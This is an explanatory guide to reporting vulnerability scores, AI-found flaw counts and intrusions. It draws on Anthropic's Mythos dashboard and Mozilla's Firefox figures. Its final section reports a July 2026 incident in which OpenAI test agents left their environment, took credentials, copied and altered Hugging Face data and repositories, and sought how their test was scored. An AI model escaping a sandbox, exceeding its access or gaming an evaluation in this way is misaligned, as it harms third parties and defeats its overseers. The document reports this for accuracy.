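FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw. CMS's *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, a guide from the US agency that runs Medicare, quotes the definition as "the probability of observing any exploitation attempts" against the flaw in the next 30 days. Failed attempts count as much as successful ones. FIRST runs a machine-learning model every day to produce the estimates, using data such as the flaw's age and description, public exploit code and mentions online. The score covers attempts anywhere in the world, so a score of 0.03 doesn't mean that a particular company has a 3% chance of being attacked.

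If a flaw's 30-day score stayed at 3% for a year, the chance of at least one attempt in that year would be 1 − 0.97^(365/30), or about 31%. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) use this conversion in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* and call it naive, since real scores change from day to day. Even so, a report should print the 30 days next to the percentage, because a low score can correspond to a much higher chance over a longer period.

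The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws known to have been exploited in the wild, meaning that attackers have used them against real targets, outside any test. An entry doesn't include how many targets there were or what they lost. The date on an entry is the day CISA listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack.

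A flaw's absence from the KEV list is weak evidence that nobody has used it. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of attackers exploiting around 12,000 flaws every month, while the KEV list held 1,226 in total when researchers examined it for a 2025 study. The EPSS figure uses a much looser test for exploitation, but the gap is so wide that any report calling a flaw "known exploited" has to name its source for that claim.

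Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. In CISA's version, an analyst considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or there is at least a public demonstration of how to, whether an attacker would gain partial or total control, whether an attacker could automate the early steps of the attack, and how badly the organisation's work and the public's well-being would suffer. The answers lead to one of four instructions: Track, Track* (watch more closely), Attend (fix sooner than usual) or Act (fix as soon as possible). AI may change some answers about automation, because agents can now do work that an analyst in 2024 would have assumed needed a person.

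| System | What it gives | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS base score | Severity from 0 to 10 if an attack succeeds | Number of users, likelihood of attack, actual attacks |
| EPSS | Chance of any attempt within 30 days | Whether the attempt works, and what it costs |
| KEV list | Confirmation that attackers have used the flaw | Number of victims, losses, date of the first attack |
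| SSVC | An instruction on how fast to act | A measure that organisations can compare |

### How far the systems disagree

The systems give such different information that they often rank the same flaws differently. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) used CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and an academic index of exploitability to score 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Only five flaws made the top 100 in all four systems, even though ties made some of those lists far longer than 100. When the researchers sorted the scores into bands, the systems agreed about as often as they would by chance. The bands don't affect the five-flaw overlap, but they make the second result weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because an EPSS score of 0.2 is well above average and still falls into a low band.

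Thirteen of the 600 flaws were on the KEV list. Twelve of them had CVSS scores of 7 or more. Nine of the 13 had EPSS scores below 0.1, and three others had no EPSS score yet. But over half of all 600 flaws also had CVSS scores of 7 or more, so most of the exploited ones would be expected to score that high even if CVSS did not distinguish them from the rest.

The fairer question is which score finds more of the dangerous flaws for the same amount of work. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, imagined a security team that can look at only 5% of new flaws, and ranked each flaw by the scores it had 30 days after publication. They then counted how many of the chosen flaws CISA added to its list in the following 180 days:

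| Flaws published | Chosen | Later added to KEV | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

Picking at random would have caught about two of the 40, so CVSS did better than chance in 2025, and EPSS did much better than CVSS. The 2026 result is too close to be conclusive. CVSS has so few possible values that thousands of flaws tie, and the team has to choose among them by some other rule. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 for 1,678 of the 1,919 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave those places to the flaws published first. The best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised the CVSS catch to 9, still far below 16. In early 2026, CVSS could have caught anywhere from 1 to 5, depending on which of the tied flaws were chosen.

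Both scores missed more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed (21 of 40 in the first group and 6 of 11 in the second). The test also leaves out flaws listed within the first 30 days, which are often the ones a defender most needs to know about.

These findings fit with those of Koscinski and colleagues, who also checked the whole KEV list and found that fewer than 20% of its flaws had reached an EPSS score of 0.5 before CISA listed them. EPSS rarely rates an attack as more likely than not, but it can still be useful for ranking, because a flaw with a score of 0.1 may score higher than 95% of the others.

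Both studies used scores from older versions of EPSS. Its developers released version 5 on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. These are the company's own figures. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised EPSS as opaque and dependent on data from a few donors, so even though outsiders can check its predictions against events, they can't easily check how it makes them.

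Two versions of CVSS can give the same flaw different scores. Hellsten and colleagues rebuilt a model of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in December 2015 and collected the known flaws in its software. For the 113 flaws that had both a version 2 and a version 3 score, the two scores differed by 1.52 points on average and by as much as 5.7. The average score was 6.37 under version 2 and 7.55 under version 3. A chart that mixed the versions could show flaws becoming more severe over the years when only the formula had changed.

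These scores cover only a small part of an attack, as the Ukrainian case shows. The attackers got in by phishing, took over the system that manages user accounts, and used the operators' own control screens to open the circuit breakers. Up to 225,000 customers lost power for about three hours. Adding up the severity scores of every flaw on that network would not have produced an estimate of the outage.

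### People who score the same flaw differently

CVSS scores also depend on who does the scoring. For a study published in 2024, Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 professional CVSS users. According to Hellsten and colleagues, the study found that different people rated the same flaw differently, and that the same person sometimes gave it a different rating the second time. Vague definitions, notably that of scope, caused much of this inconsistency.

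A disagreement over scope can change a flaw's severity rating. Suppose two analysts score the flaw above that needs a click, and disagree only on whether the damage crosses a security boundary. The analyst who thinks it stays inside reports 8.8, "High". The other uses the formula for changed scope and reports 9.6, "Critical".

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, objects to scoring the flaws in some software. Curl moves data across the internet, and other developers have built its library into billions of phones, cars, televisions and servers. Stenberg's January 2025 blog post, *CVSS is dead to us*, argues that curl's developers cannot know how all those products use the library, so they cannot honestly give a flaw in it a single severity score. Curl's team refuses to supply CVSS scores and instead rates flaws as low, medium, high or critical.

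Others then supply the scores. In 2023 the National Vulnerability Database gave an old curl bug a score of 9.8. By Stenberg's account, the bug's worst effect was to shorten the wait before a retry if a user had asked for an absurdly long one. The database later lowered the score to 3.3.

FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 added advice on how to score libraries, and the general rule of assuming a reasonable worst case applies to them too. This makes the scoring more consistent but doesn't resolve Stenberg's objection. The worst case for a library is the most dangerous use that any product makes of it, and most people who see the score will be using some other product. Curl's own scale partly shares this problem. Its developers know the code, but they still have to choose one word to cover every use.

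The broader defence of CVSS is that its critics fault it for not measuring risk, which it was never meant to do. FIRST states that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk, which also depends on how likely an attack is and what the victim stands to lose. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding the threat and environmental metrics before deciding what to fix. The 2025 results of Martinuz and Ceravolo also show that the base score has some value as a guide to exploitation. This is a good defence of the formula, but it doesn't excuse a report that labels a base score "risk". People will go on using the base score that way as long as it is the only one most of them can find.

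### Who assigns the score since April 2026

Until recently, readers could expect a second opinion on a flaw's severity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, aimed to analyse every new CVE and gave each one a severity score of its own, even if the organisation that submitted the flaw, often the software's maker, had already scored it.

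NIST (2026) ended this practice on 15 April. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same period a year earlier. NIST had analysed almost 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but was still falling behind. It now prioritises flaws that meet certain criteria and labels the rest "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". It no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitter has provided one. It also moved its backlog of unanalysed flaws published before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category. Users can email NIST to request an analysis of a particular flaw.

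Reporters can misread the new labels. "Lowest priority" describes a flaw's place in NIST's queue, and NIST warns that such flaws may have a significant impact on the systems they affect. A flaw without a NIST score may be trivial, or it may still be in the queue.

The term "NVD score" was already imprecise before the change. In the 2025 group that Martinuz and Ceravolo studied, the scores they used came from NIST's analysts for only 19.6% of the flaws and from other organisations for 62.8%. The remaining 17.6% had no usable score. When the researchers discarded the scores from other organisations, the number of later-exploited flaws that CVSS caught fell from 5 to 1. The NVD had published all of these scores, so a reporter who wrote "according to the NVD" would usually have credited NIST with a score that another organisation had assigned.

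### What to print with a score

A severity score quoted on its own can quickly go out of date, as happened with CVE-2025-68613, a flaw from the same study. The database published it on 19 December 2025. A week later it had a severity score of 9.9 from an outside organisation and an EPSS score of 3.5%. By day 30 NIST's analysts had given it 8.8, and its EPSS score had risen to 63.8%. CISA added it to the list of exploited flaws on 11 March 2026. Articles calling it "9.9, Critical" in December and "8.8, High" in January could both have been accurate, but readers could not have learned from either severity score that attacks had become much more likely.

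A report that gives a severity score should therefore name the scoring system and its version, who assigned the score, which groups of metrics it includes, and the date. If an AI rated its own finding, the report should name the model as the scorer. Known exploitation belongs on a separate line, with its own source and date. For the 9.8 flaw in the worked example, the entry might read:

- **Severity:** 9.8 (Critical), CVSS 3.1, base metrics only, assigned by the software's maker on 2 March 2026. Vector string attached (network attack, low complexity, no login, no user action, damage stays inside the boundary, all three impacts high).
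- **Known exploitation:** not on CISA's list as of 20 March 2026; the maker says it has seen no attacks.

An EPSS score can go on a third line, with its date, the model version and the words "within 30 days". Only the second line shows whether anyone is known to have attacked, though it will often be the dullest of the three and editors will want to cut it.

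## Counting the flaws an AI finds in real software

A severity score describes one flaw, but announcements about software flaws found by AI usually give a total, such as "thousands of vulnerabilities". That total could be the number of times a model flagged a possible flaw, the number of flaws programmers have fixed, or something in between. In Anthropic's public count, the number flagged is about 60 times the number fixed.

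### From 37,966 candidates to 629 fixes

Anthropic (2026) runs a dashboard of the flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software, which is software whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. On 2 November 2026 it showed:

| Stage | Findings | Share of all candidates | Share of an earlier stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 37,966 | 100% | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% | 16.8% of candidates |
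| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% | see below |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% | 71.5% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% | 12.4% of those reported |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms try to reproduce some candidates and count a finding as confirmed if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the program's maintainers will never fix it. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied. "Patched" means that the maintainer has released a fix, which many users may not have installed.

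The reported findings in the table include unconfirmed ones, so the table can't be read as a funnel in which each row is part of the row above. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had gone through outside review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, or 63%, straight to maintainers, with a warning on the dashboard that they may contain false positives. Maintainers had therefore heard about 31% of the 6,009 confirmed findings, not the 85% that comes from dividing 5,087 by 6,009.

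By May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 unreviewed findings, and the only reason it gave then was that some maintainers had asked for them. The November dashboard mentions such requests as one case among others and doesn't break down the number sent. It describes human review as the step that limits the whole process, so skipping it gets warnings out sooner but leaves maintainers to weed out mistakes.

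The dashboard also shows 733 identifiers issued for these findings: 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. Only some are public so far. One flaw can have both kinds of identifier, so the number of flaws may be lower than 733. A flaw can also get an identifier before anyone has repaired it, so the total doesn't show how many have been fixed.

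Totals can fall over time. Three of the November figures, including the number of reports, were lower than in October, mainly because Anthropic had found that many of its reports described the same bugs as other reports.

### Why the 94.2% doesn't apply to every candidate

Multiplying 37,966 candidates by 94.2% gives about 35,800 real flaws, but this assumes the firms reviewed a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious, so the 31,590 unreviewed candidates probably contain more mistakes and more trivial bugs, though nobody has measured how many. The total would be about 21,800 if half of them were real and 6,009 if none were.

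A success rate measured mostly on memory errors may be too high for other types of flaw. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that memory errors are unusually easy to verify, because a standard tool detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't. All 112 memory errors that an earlier Claude model reported to Firefox's developers were real. The tool often can't detect a mistake in a program's logic, such as letting the wrong user read a file.

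Mythos Preview did much worse on curl, a data-transfer program. It reported five vulnerabilities, but curl's developers found that three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug, leaving one real vulnerability (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, but a maintainer who receives an unreviewed batch should not assume that 94% of the findings are valid.

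### "Thousands" of serious flaws

The dispute over these numbers began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected companies and open-source developers use the model to find flaws before attackers do. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model had identified "thousands" of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it found, so Anthropic could describe only a few.

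Hired experts checked 198 of Claude's reports. They gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of them and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the rest, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. Tom's Hardware objected in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* that the claim of thousands relied on "just 198 manual reviews".

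The main problem was how Anthropic chose the sample, not its size. It sent the experts the flaws it thought most severe, so their agreement was weak evidence about the others. A random sample of 198 flaws would have estimated the rate of agreement to within about 4 percentage points.

In April, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on which flaws attackers are using, searched the public CVE catalogue for these flaws and found 75 records containing the word "Anthropic". Of these, 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products that connect to them, and 40 credited people working at or with Anthropic. Only one record, for a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, was explicitly tied to Glasswing. The search could not disprove the claim, because most of the flaws were still secret and the organisations that write CVE records fill in the credits however they like.

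Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave better figures on 22 May. Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and high or critical in severity. The April claim was about serious flaws, so the lower percentage is the right one for checking it. Anthropic applied that percentage to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This was still an extrapolation, but it rested on a much larger sample and covered only findings that the model had rated high or critical, like those in the sample.

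That day's dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, according to Coopersmith's (2026) message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that contractors were checking every report before it was sent, and promised to announce any loosening of this rule in advance. By 22 May, 71% of the reports had been sent without that check.

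The November data support part of the April claim. The dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings. The firms rated 1,411 of these high or critical, but only 189 critical, so the public evidence falls far short of the projected "over a thousand" critical flaws. The comparison leaves out some confirmed findings, which may include more high or critical flaws, and the dashboard doesn't cover commercial software, which the April claim did. Anthropic also said in May that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Most of those were in the partners' own software, and outsiders cannot yet check the count.

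The research group Epoch AI has evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's counting. It tracked CVE records from 21 large software organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. The number of high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly number before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI thinks AI almost certainly caused some of the increase, but notes that more people had also started looking for flaws.

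### What Anthropic kept back

Many critics objected more to the secrecy than to the numbers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained, "It just says 'trust us'", and found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws (Schneier, 2026). Anthropic replies that publishing a description of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The software industry usually waits 90 days after finding a flaw before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to update.

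This is a good reason to withhold a program's name and the location of its flaw, but not to withhold totals. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on a security blog, complained in April that Anthropic's main technical document on the model had no list of CVEs, no breakdown by severity and no false-positive rate. A full list would have exposed users, but the severity breakdown and false-positive rate would not have helped attackers. Anthropic published both kinds of figures in May, and it could have released whatever figures it already had in April.

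The argument for secrecy also weakens when the waiting period ends. Garrity (2026) reported in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that, by late July, more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own deadline without being made public. Anthropic updated its list in late August, but the dashboard then counted 421 patched flaws while the list showed 202, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures.

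### Mozilla's 271 flaws in Firefox

Mozilla can check and repair Firefox's code itself, so its count avoids several of these problems. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced in April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's security advisory from the same day listed only 41 CVE entries, three of which credited Claude. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* (2026) asked whether the real figure was "271 or Maybe 3". SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* inferred from the gap that many of the bugs were probably minor.

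Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) cleared this up two weeks later. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself into shared CVE records instead of following the usual rule of one record per flaw. Three such records in Firefox 150 cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is higher than 271 because the records also include bugs that Mozilla found in other ways. The three CVEs that credit Claude were for bugs that Anthropic had reported earlier, and they weren't part of the 271.

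Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In June, flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) still said that the 271 came down to "roughly three", about a month after Mozilla had published its explanation.

Mozilla gives a "high" rating to bugs with certain kinds of memory error and assumes that an attacker could exploit them with enough effort. It generally doesn't write an exploit to check, so the rating doesn't mean that someone could take over a user's computer with the bug. Firefox also has several layers of protection, and an attacker usually needs to combine several bugs to get through them. Some of the 12 bug reports that Mozilla made public describe ways out of the browser's sandbox, which work only for an attacker who has already taken over the process inside it.

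Mozilla also defines "critical" differently from others, reserving it for serious flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. None of the 271 got that label, but that zero isn't comparable to the number of critical flaws on Anthropic's dashboard.

### Why so few patches

Only 12.4% of Anthropic's reports had led to a patch by November, possibly because many of the reports were wrong. In September, Garrity questioned the accuracy rate because the public list had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). A withdrawal doesn't prove that a finding was false, though, because Anthropic also withdraws entries to replace them with edited versions.

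Maintainers' lack of time explains at least some of the gap. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. On average, they took two weeks to patch a serious bug that Mythos Preview found. Anthropic also misses some fixes, because maintainers don't always announce them.

The number of patches depends heavily on who has to write them, and software makers that pay people to repair their own code can move much faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. Anthropic says companies used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software.

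Anthropic predicted in May that many more patches would soon arrive, because most of its reports were less than 90 days old. The number of patched flaws rose from 97 to 629. But even if all 629 had been among the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those reports, minus any that Anthropic has since removed as duplicates, would still have had no patch more than five months later. Patches remain the strongest evidence that maintainers took a finding seriously, but the number of patches is a minimum for the number of real flaws and gives little indication of the maximum.

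### Three opinions on how serious a flaw is

For a single flaw, Anthropic's list can include severity ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the software's maintainer. These ratings agree more closely for some sets of flaws than for others.

| Comparison | Findings compared | Claude: high or critical | Other rater: high or critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers, May | 1,752 that Claude rated high or critical | 100% | 62.4% |
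| Outside firms, November | 1,868 on the public list | 76.6% | 75.5% |
| Maintainers, September | those with both ratings | 91.5% | 51.3% |

The November comparison probably overstates Claude's accuracy. Claude gave the same rating as the firms in 88% of cases, but the comparison covers fewer than a third of the findings the firms had reviewed. It includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports the serious ones first, so many findings that the firms rejected or marked down are probably missing. The May figure includes those findings. Even in the November data, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings, and when their ratings differed, Claude's was higher three times out of four.

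Maintainers gave much lower ratings than Claude. Anthropic attributes the difference to projects' own severity rules, which Claude doesn't see. Maintainers may also know that outsiders can't reach the flawed code, or may prefer not to call their own program critically flawed. Garrity points out that the list doesn't include the CVSS choices behind the ratings, so nobody can tell which explanation is right. Until someone can, a report that uses Claude's ratings should describe the flaws as "rated high or critical by the model" and print the maintainer's rating alongside if there is one.

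### When attackers use a flaw that an AI found

A confirmed flaw shows that an attack may be possible. Nobody loses data or money until someone uses the flaw, and if users install a fix first, the discovery has probably prevented harm.

Attackers have exploited a few of the flaws that AI has helped to find. Garrity combined two lists of such flaws and got 1,061, of which 14 (1.3%) were known to have been exploited in the wild by mid-2026. He used VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws, which is much broader than the US government's. Among 126 published CVEs from Anthropic's programme, he found one that had been exploited.

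Garrity compares the 1.3% with a rate of 1.4% for all flaws in the same six months and sees no sign that AI-found flaws are especially dangerous. The comparison is rough. The 1.4% is the number of flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited, including old ones, divided by the number newly published. The 1.3% is the share of one fixed group of flaws that had been exploited. Many flaws in that group were only weeks or months old, and attackers often start using a flaw much later.

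The one flaw from Anthropic's programme was in Ghost, a system for publishing blogs and newsletters. It let an attacker read a site's database without logging in. Security Affairs' *Ghost CMS flaw abused to push ClickFix attacks on hundreds of sites* reported that attackers used the flaw to obtain a key that gave them control of a site, then added malicious code to its articles to infect readers. ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026), a government notice from May, reported more than 700 affected domains. SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites* reported that they included Harvard and Oxford sites.

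"AI-found flaw used to hack 700 websites" would be an accurate headline, but many readers would think an AI did the hacking. Claude only found the flaw. Ghost's developers fixed it in February, and the attackers targeted sites that had not installed the update. The figure of 700 counts the altered websites, which are the confirmed impact. It doesn't measure how many of those sites' readers ended up with malware.

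### What to print with a count

A report that states how many flaws an AI found should include every line of the table below, with a date, and "unknown" where there is no figure. The last column shows the entries for the 271 flaws in Firefox 150, based on Mozilla's May 2026 account.

| Line | What to enter | Firefox 150 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | Everything the model flagged, and which model | Unknown; Claude Mythos Preview |
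| Reviewed | How many people checked, who they were and how they chose | Unknown; Mozilla's own staff |
| Confirmed | How many were real, and whether this includes duplicates and bugs nobody will fix | 271 |
| Severity | The number at each level, and who rated them | 180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low; Mozilla |
| Reported | How many went to maintainers, and how many of those nobody had reviewed | Not applicable, as Mozilla ran the search |
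| Acknowledged | How many maintainers replied to, and how many they accepted | Not applicable |
| Patched | How many have a released fix | 271 |
| Public records | How many CVEs or advisories, and how many flaws each covers | 3 shared CVEs, covering 316 bugs in all |
| Exploited in the wild | How many, according to which list | None known to Mozilla |
| Confirmed impact | What attackers reached or changed, and the evidence | None known |

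## Reporting an intrusion: what was reached, taken, changed and damaged

When an attacker gets into a real system without permission, readers want to know how much the victim lost. "Breached" and "compromised" are too vague for this, because they can describe an intruder who looked at one file or one who wiped a thousand machines. A more useful report states separately what the attacker attempted, reached, read, copied, changed and damaged, and then what else the attacker could have reached.

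### Seven lines for one intrusion

| Line | What goes on it | Typical evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempted | Everything the attacker tried, including what failed | The attacker's own records, blocked requests, failed logins |
| Reached | Machines, accounts and stores of data the attacker got into | Login records, commands that ran |
| Read | Data the attacker opened | Access logs for files and databases |
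| Copied | Data the attacker moved somewhere else | Records of outgoing traffic, copies found elsewhere |
| Changed | Anything the attacker altered, added or deleted | Change histories, comparison with a clean backup |
| Damaged | What people or organisations lost | Repair costs, hours of lost service, notices to those affected |
| Could have been reached | Whatever else the attacker's access allowed | A list of what each stolen account or key was permitted to do |

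The entries from "reached" to "damaged" are confirmed impact if the report names the evidence for them, and those under "damaged" are also realized harm. The last line is the blast radius. Failed attempts usually do the victim little harm, but defenders can learn from them what the attacker was after.

A report needs separate evidence for what was reached, taken, changed and damaged, because evidence for one rarely establishes another. An attacker can copy a locked archive without reading any of it, or read a password and never use it. If a line would otherwise be blank, the report should say either that someone searched and found nothing or that nobody knows, because many readers will take a blank to mean zero.

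### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, and had left their test environment.

Investigators had unusually good evidence because it came from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face had its own server logs and recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used. OpenAI had its models' transcripts. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary in full. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, which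 is good evidence that both companies were investigating the same attack. The two accounts are not fully independent, though, because OpenAI contributed to the July timeline.

Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions in the timeline failed. It also reported that the agents issued destructive commands to cloud services only as dry runs, which test a command without carrying it out. With that added, the seven lines look like this:

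| Line | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempted | About 17,600 recovered actions, most of which failed | Hugging Face, Fortune |
| Reached | 41 production servers, which ran the agents' code; full control of at least one machine | OpenAI |
| Read | Keys to databases, cloud accounts, code and staff messaging; customer records tied to search queries | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
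| Copied | Four private code repositories; private test data, including one file of 731 MB | OpenAI |
| Changed | One private code repository; new programs started on connected servers; no altered software found to have shipped | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
| Damaged | Some privacy, for the owners of five customer datasets; the cost of rebuilding servers and replacing keys, amount unknown | Hugging Face, Hugging Face |
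| Could have been reached | Whatever else the stolen keys opened; extent unknown | Inferred from the keys |

A one-sentence version could read, "AI agents being tested at OpenAI ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and some private data, and altered one repository, but investigators found no sign that altered software reached users."

The count of 17,600 actions is the largest number in the table but the least informative about harm, because an action could be a single command. Hugging Face also grouped these actions into about 6,280 clusters, so either number could describe the same attack. Both are minimums because they cover only what Hugging Face recovered.

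The length of the intrusion depends on which event counts as its start. The recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a campaign of roughly four and a half days. But the agents spent much of the first two days on other parties' systems. OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's production servers to 04:38 on 11 July. Reporting that AI spent four and a half days inside Hugging Face would nearly double the actual time of about two and a half days.

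The "changed" line needs the most careful wording. The agents used a stolen key to alter a private repository and opened a draft pull request, which is a proposal to add a change to the main code. This set off Hugging Face's automatic checks, which ran the agents' code and sent a signal over the network. The change never reached the main code or a release. "AI altered Hugging Face's source code" and "no altered software shipped" are both true, but neither supports the claim that Hugging Face's software was never at risk. A report that gives only the reassuring outcome leaves out the fact that the agents had write access to the repository. Dubach recommends separating what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed.

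The word "copied" can also hide whether the data was exposed to other people. One agent copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one, where others could have read them. A report should add how long the rows stayed public and whether anyone downloaded them, or say that this is unknown.

A report can easily overstate how far an intrusion extended. The agents got a list of about 54 destinations from the system that controls access to Hugging Face's servers, but listing a destination isn't the same as entering it. OpenAI's detailed account of the attack describes the agents' access to one cluster of servers as read-only, though its summary calls it "administrator-equivalent access", which sounds like the power to change anything there. The agents did start programs of their own in other clusters. They also had working keys to the staff messaging system, but that doesn't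 establish that they read anyone's messages.

Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. The seven lines would be the same whichever company had built the model, which is a good reason to fill them in before arguing about blame.

### What changed between 16 July and 26 August

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) identified its own models on 21 July. Over the next five weeks, later accounts changed or filled in much of the story:

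| Question | Early account | Later account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which AI was it? | Unknown (16 July) | GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model" (21 July); the second was a research prototype never meant for release (28 July) |
| How many actions? | "Tens of thousands", with more than 17,000 recorded (16 July) | About 17,600 recovered (27 July) |
| Was customer data affected? | Still under assessment (16 July) | Five datasets, and records tied to search queries (27 July) |
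| How many credentials? | "Several" (16 July) | Keys to many internal systems, and dozens of keys to outside services (26 August) |
| Were other services involved? | Not mentioned (21 July) | Four accounts on four services (28 July) |
| What were the agents after? | Test solutions (21 and 27 July) | Mainly information about how the test was scored (26 August, outside reviewers) |

Some of these differences are not corrections. "Tens of thousands" may have been an estimate of everything the agents did, and 17,000 the part that Hugging Face had on record. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the larger figure on 20 July. A writer who uses that article should give the later figure and include the word "recovered".

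An accurate statement can also leave a false impression. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally", and a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. According to its August report, the alert came on 19 July, six days after the last recovered action, and concerned OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI linked the activity to the attack the next day, after contacting Hugging Face about stolen credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, named this as a favourite detail from a talk OpenAI gave in early August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that an internal team had seen warning signs in late May.

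OpenAI handled its July changes well by putting dated updates above the original statement and leaving the old wording in place, so readers can compare the two. Anthropic's correction to the post about its own incidents is less helpful. In a note at the end, dated 3 August, Anthropic says it corrected the name of an evaluation but doesn't give the wrong name, so readers of the new version can't tell which earlier articles repeated the mistake.

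A good correction includes the date, the old claim, the new claim and the source of the new one. For the Hugging Face story, a newspaper could have printed:

- **Corrected 28 July 2026:** On 21 July this article described one of the models as a "pre-release" model. OpenAI now says it was an internal research prototype that was never intended for release.
- **Updated 27 July 2026:** On 16 July Hugging Face was still assessing whether the attack had affected customer data. It now says the agents accessed five customer datasets.

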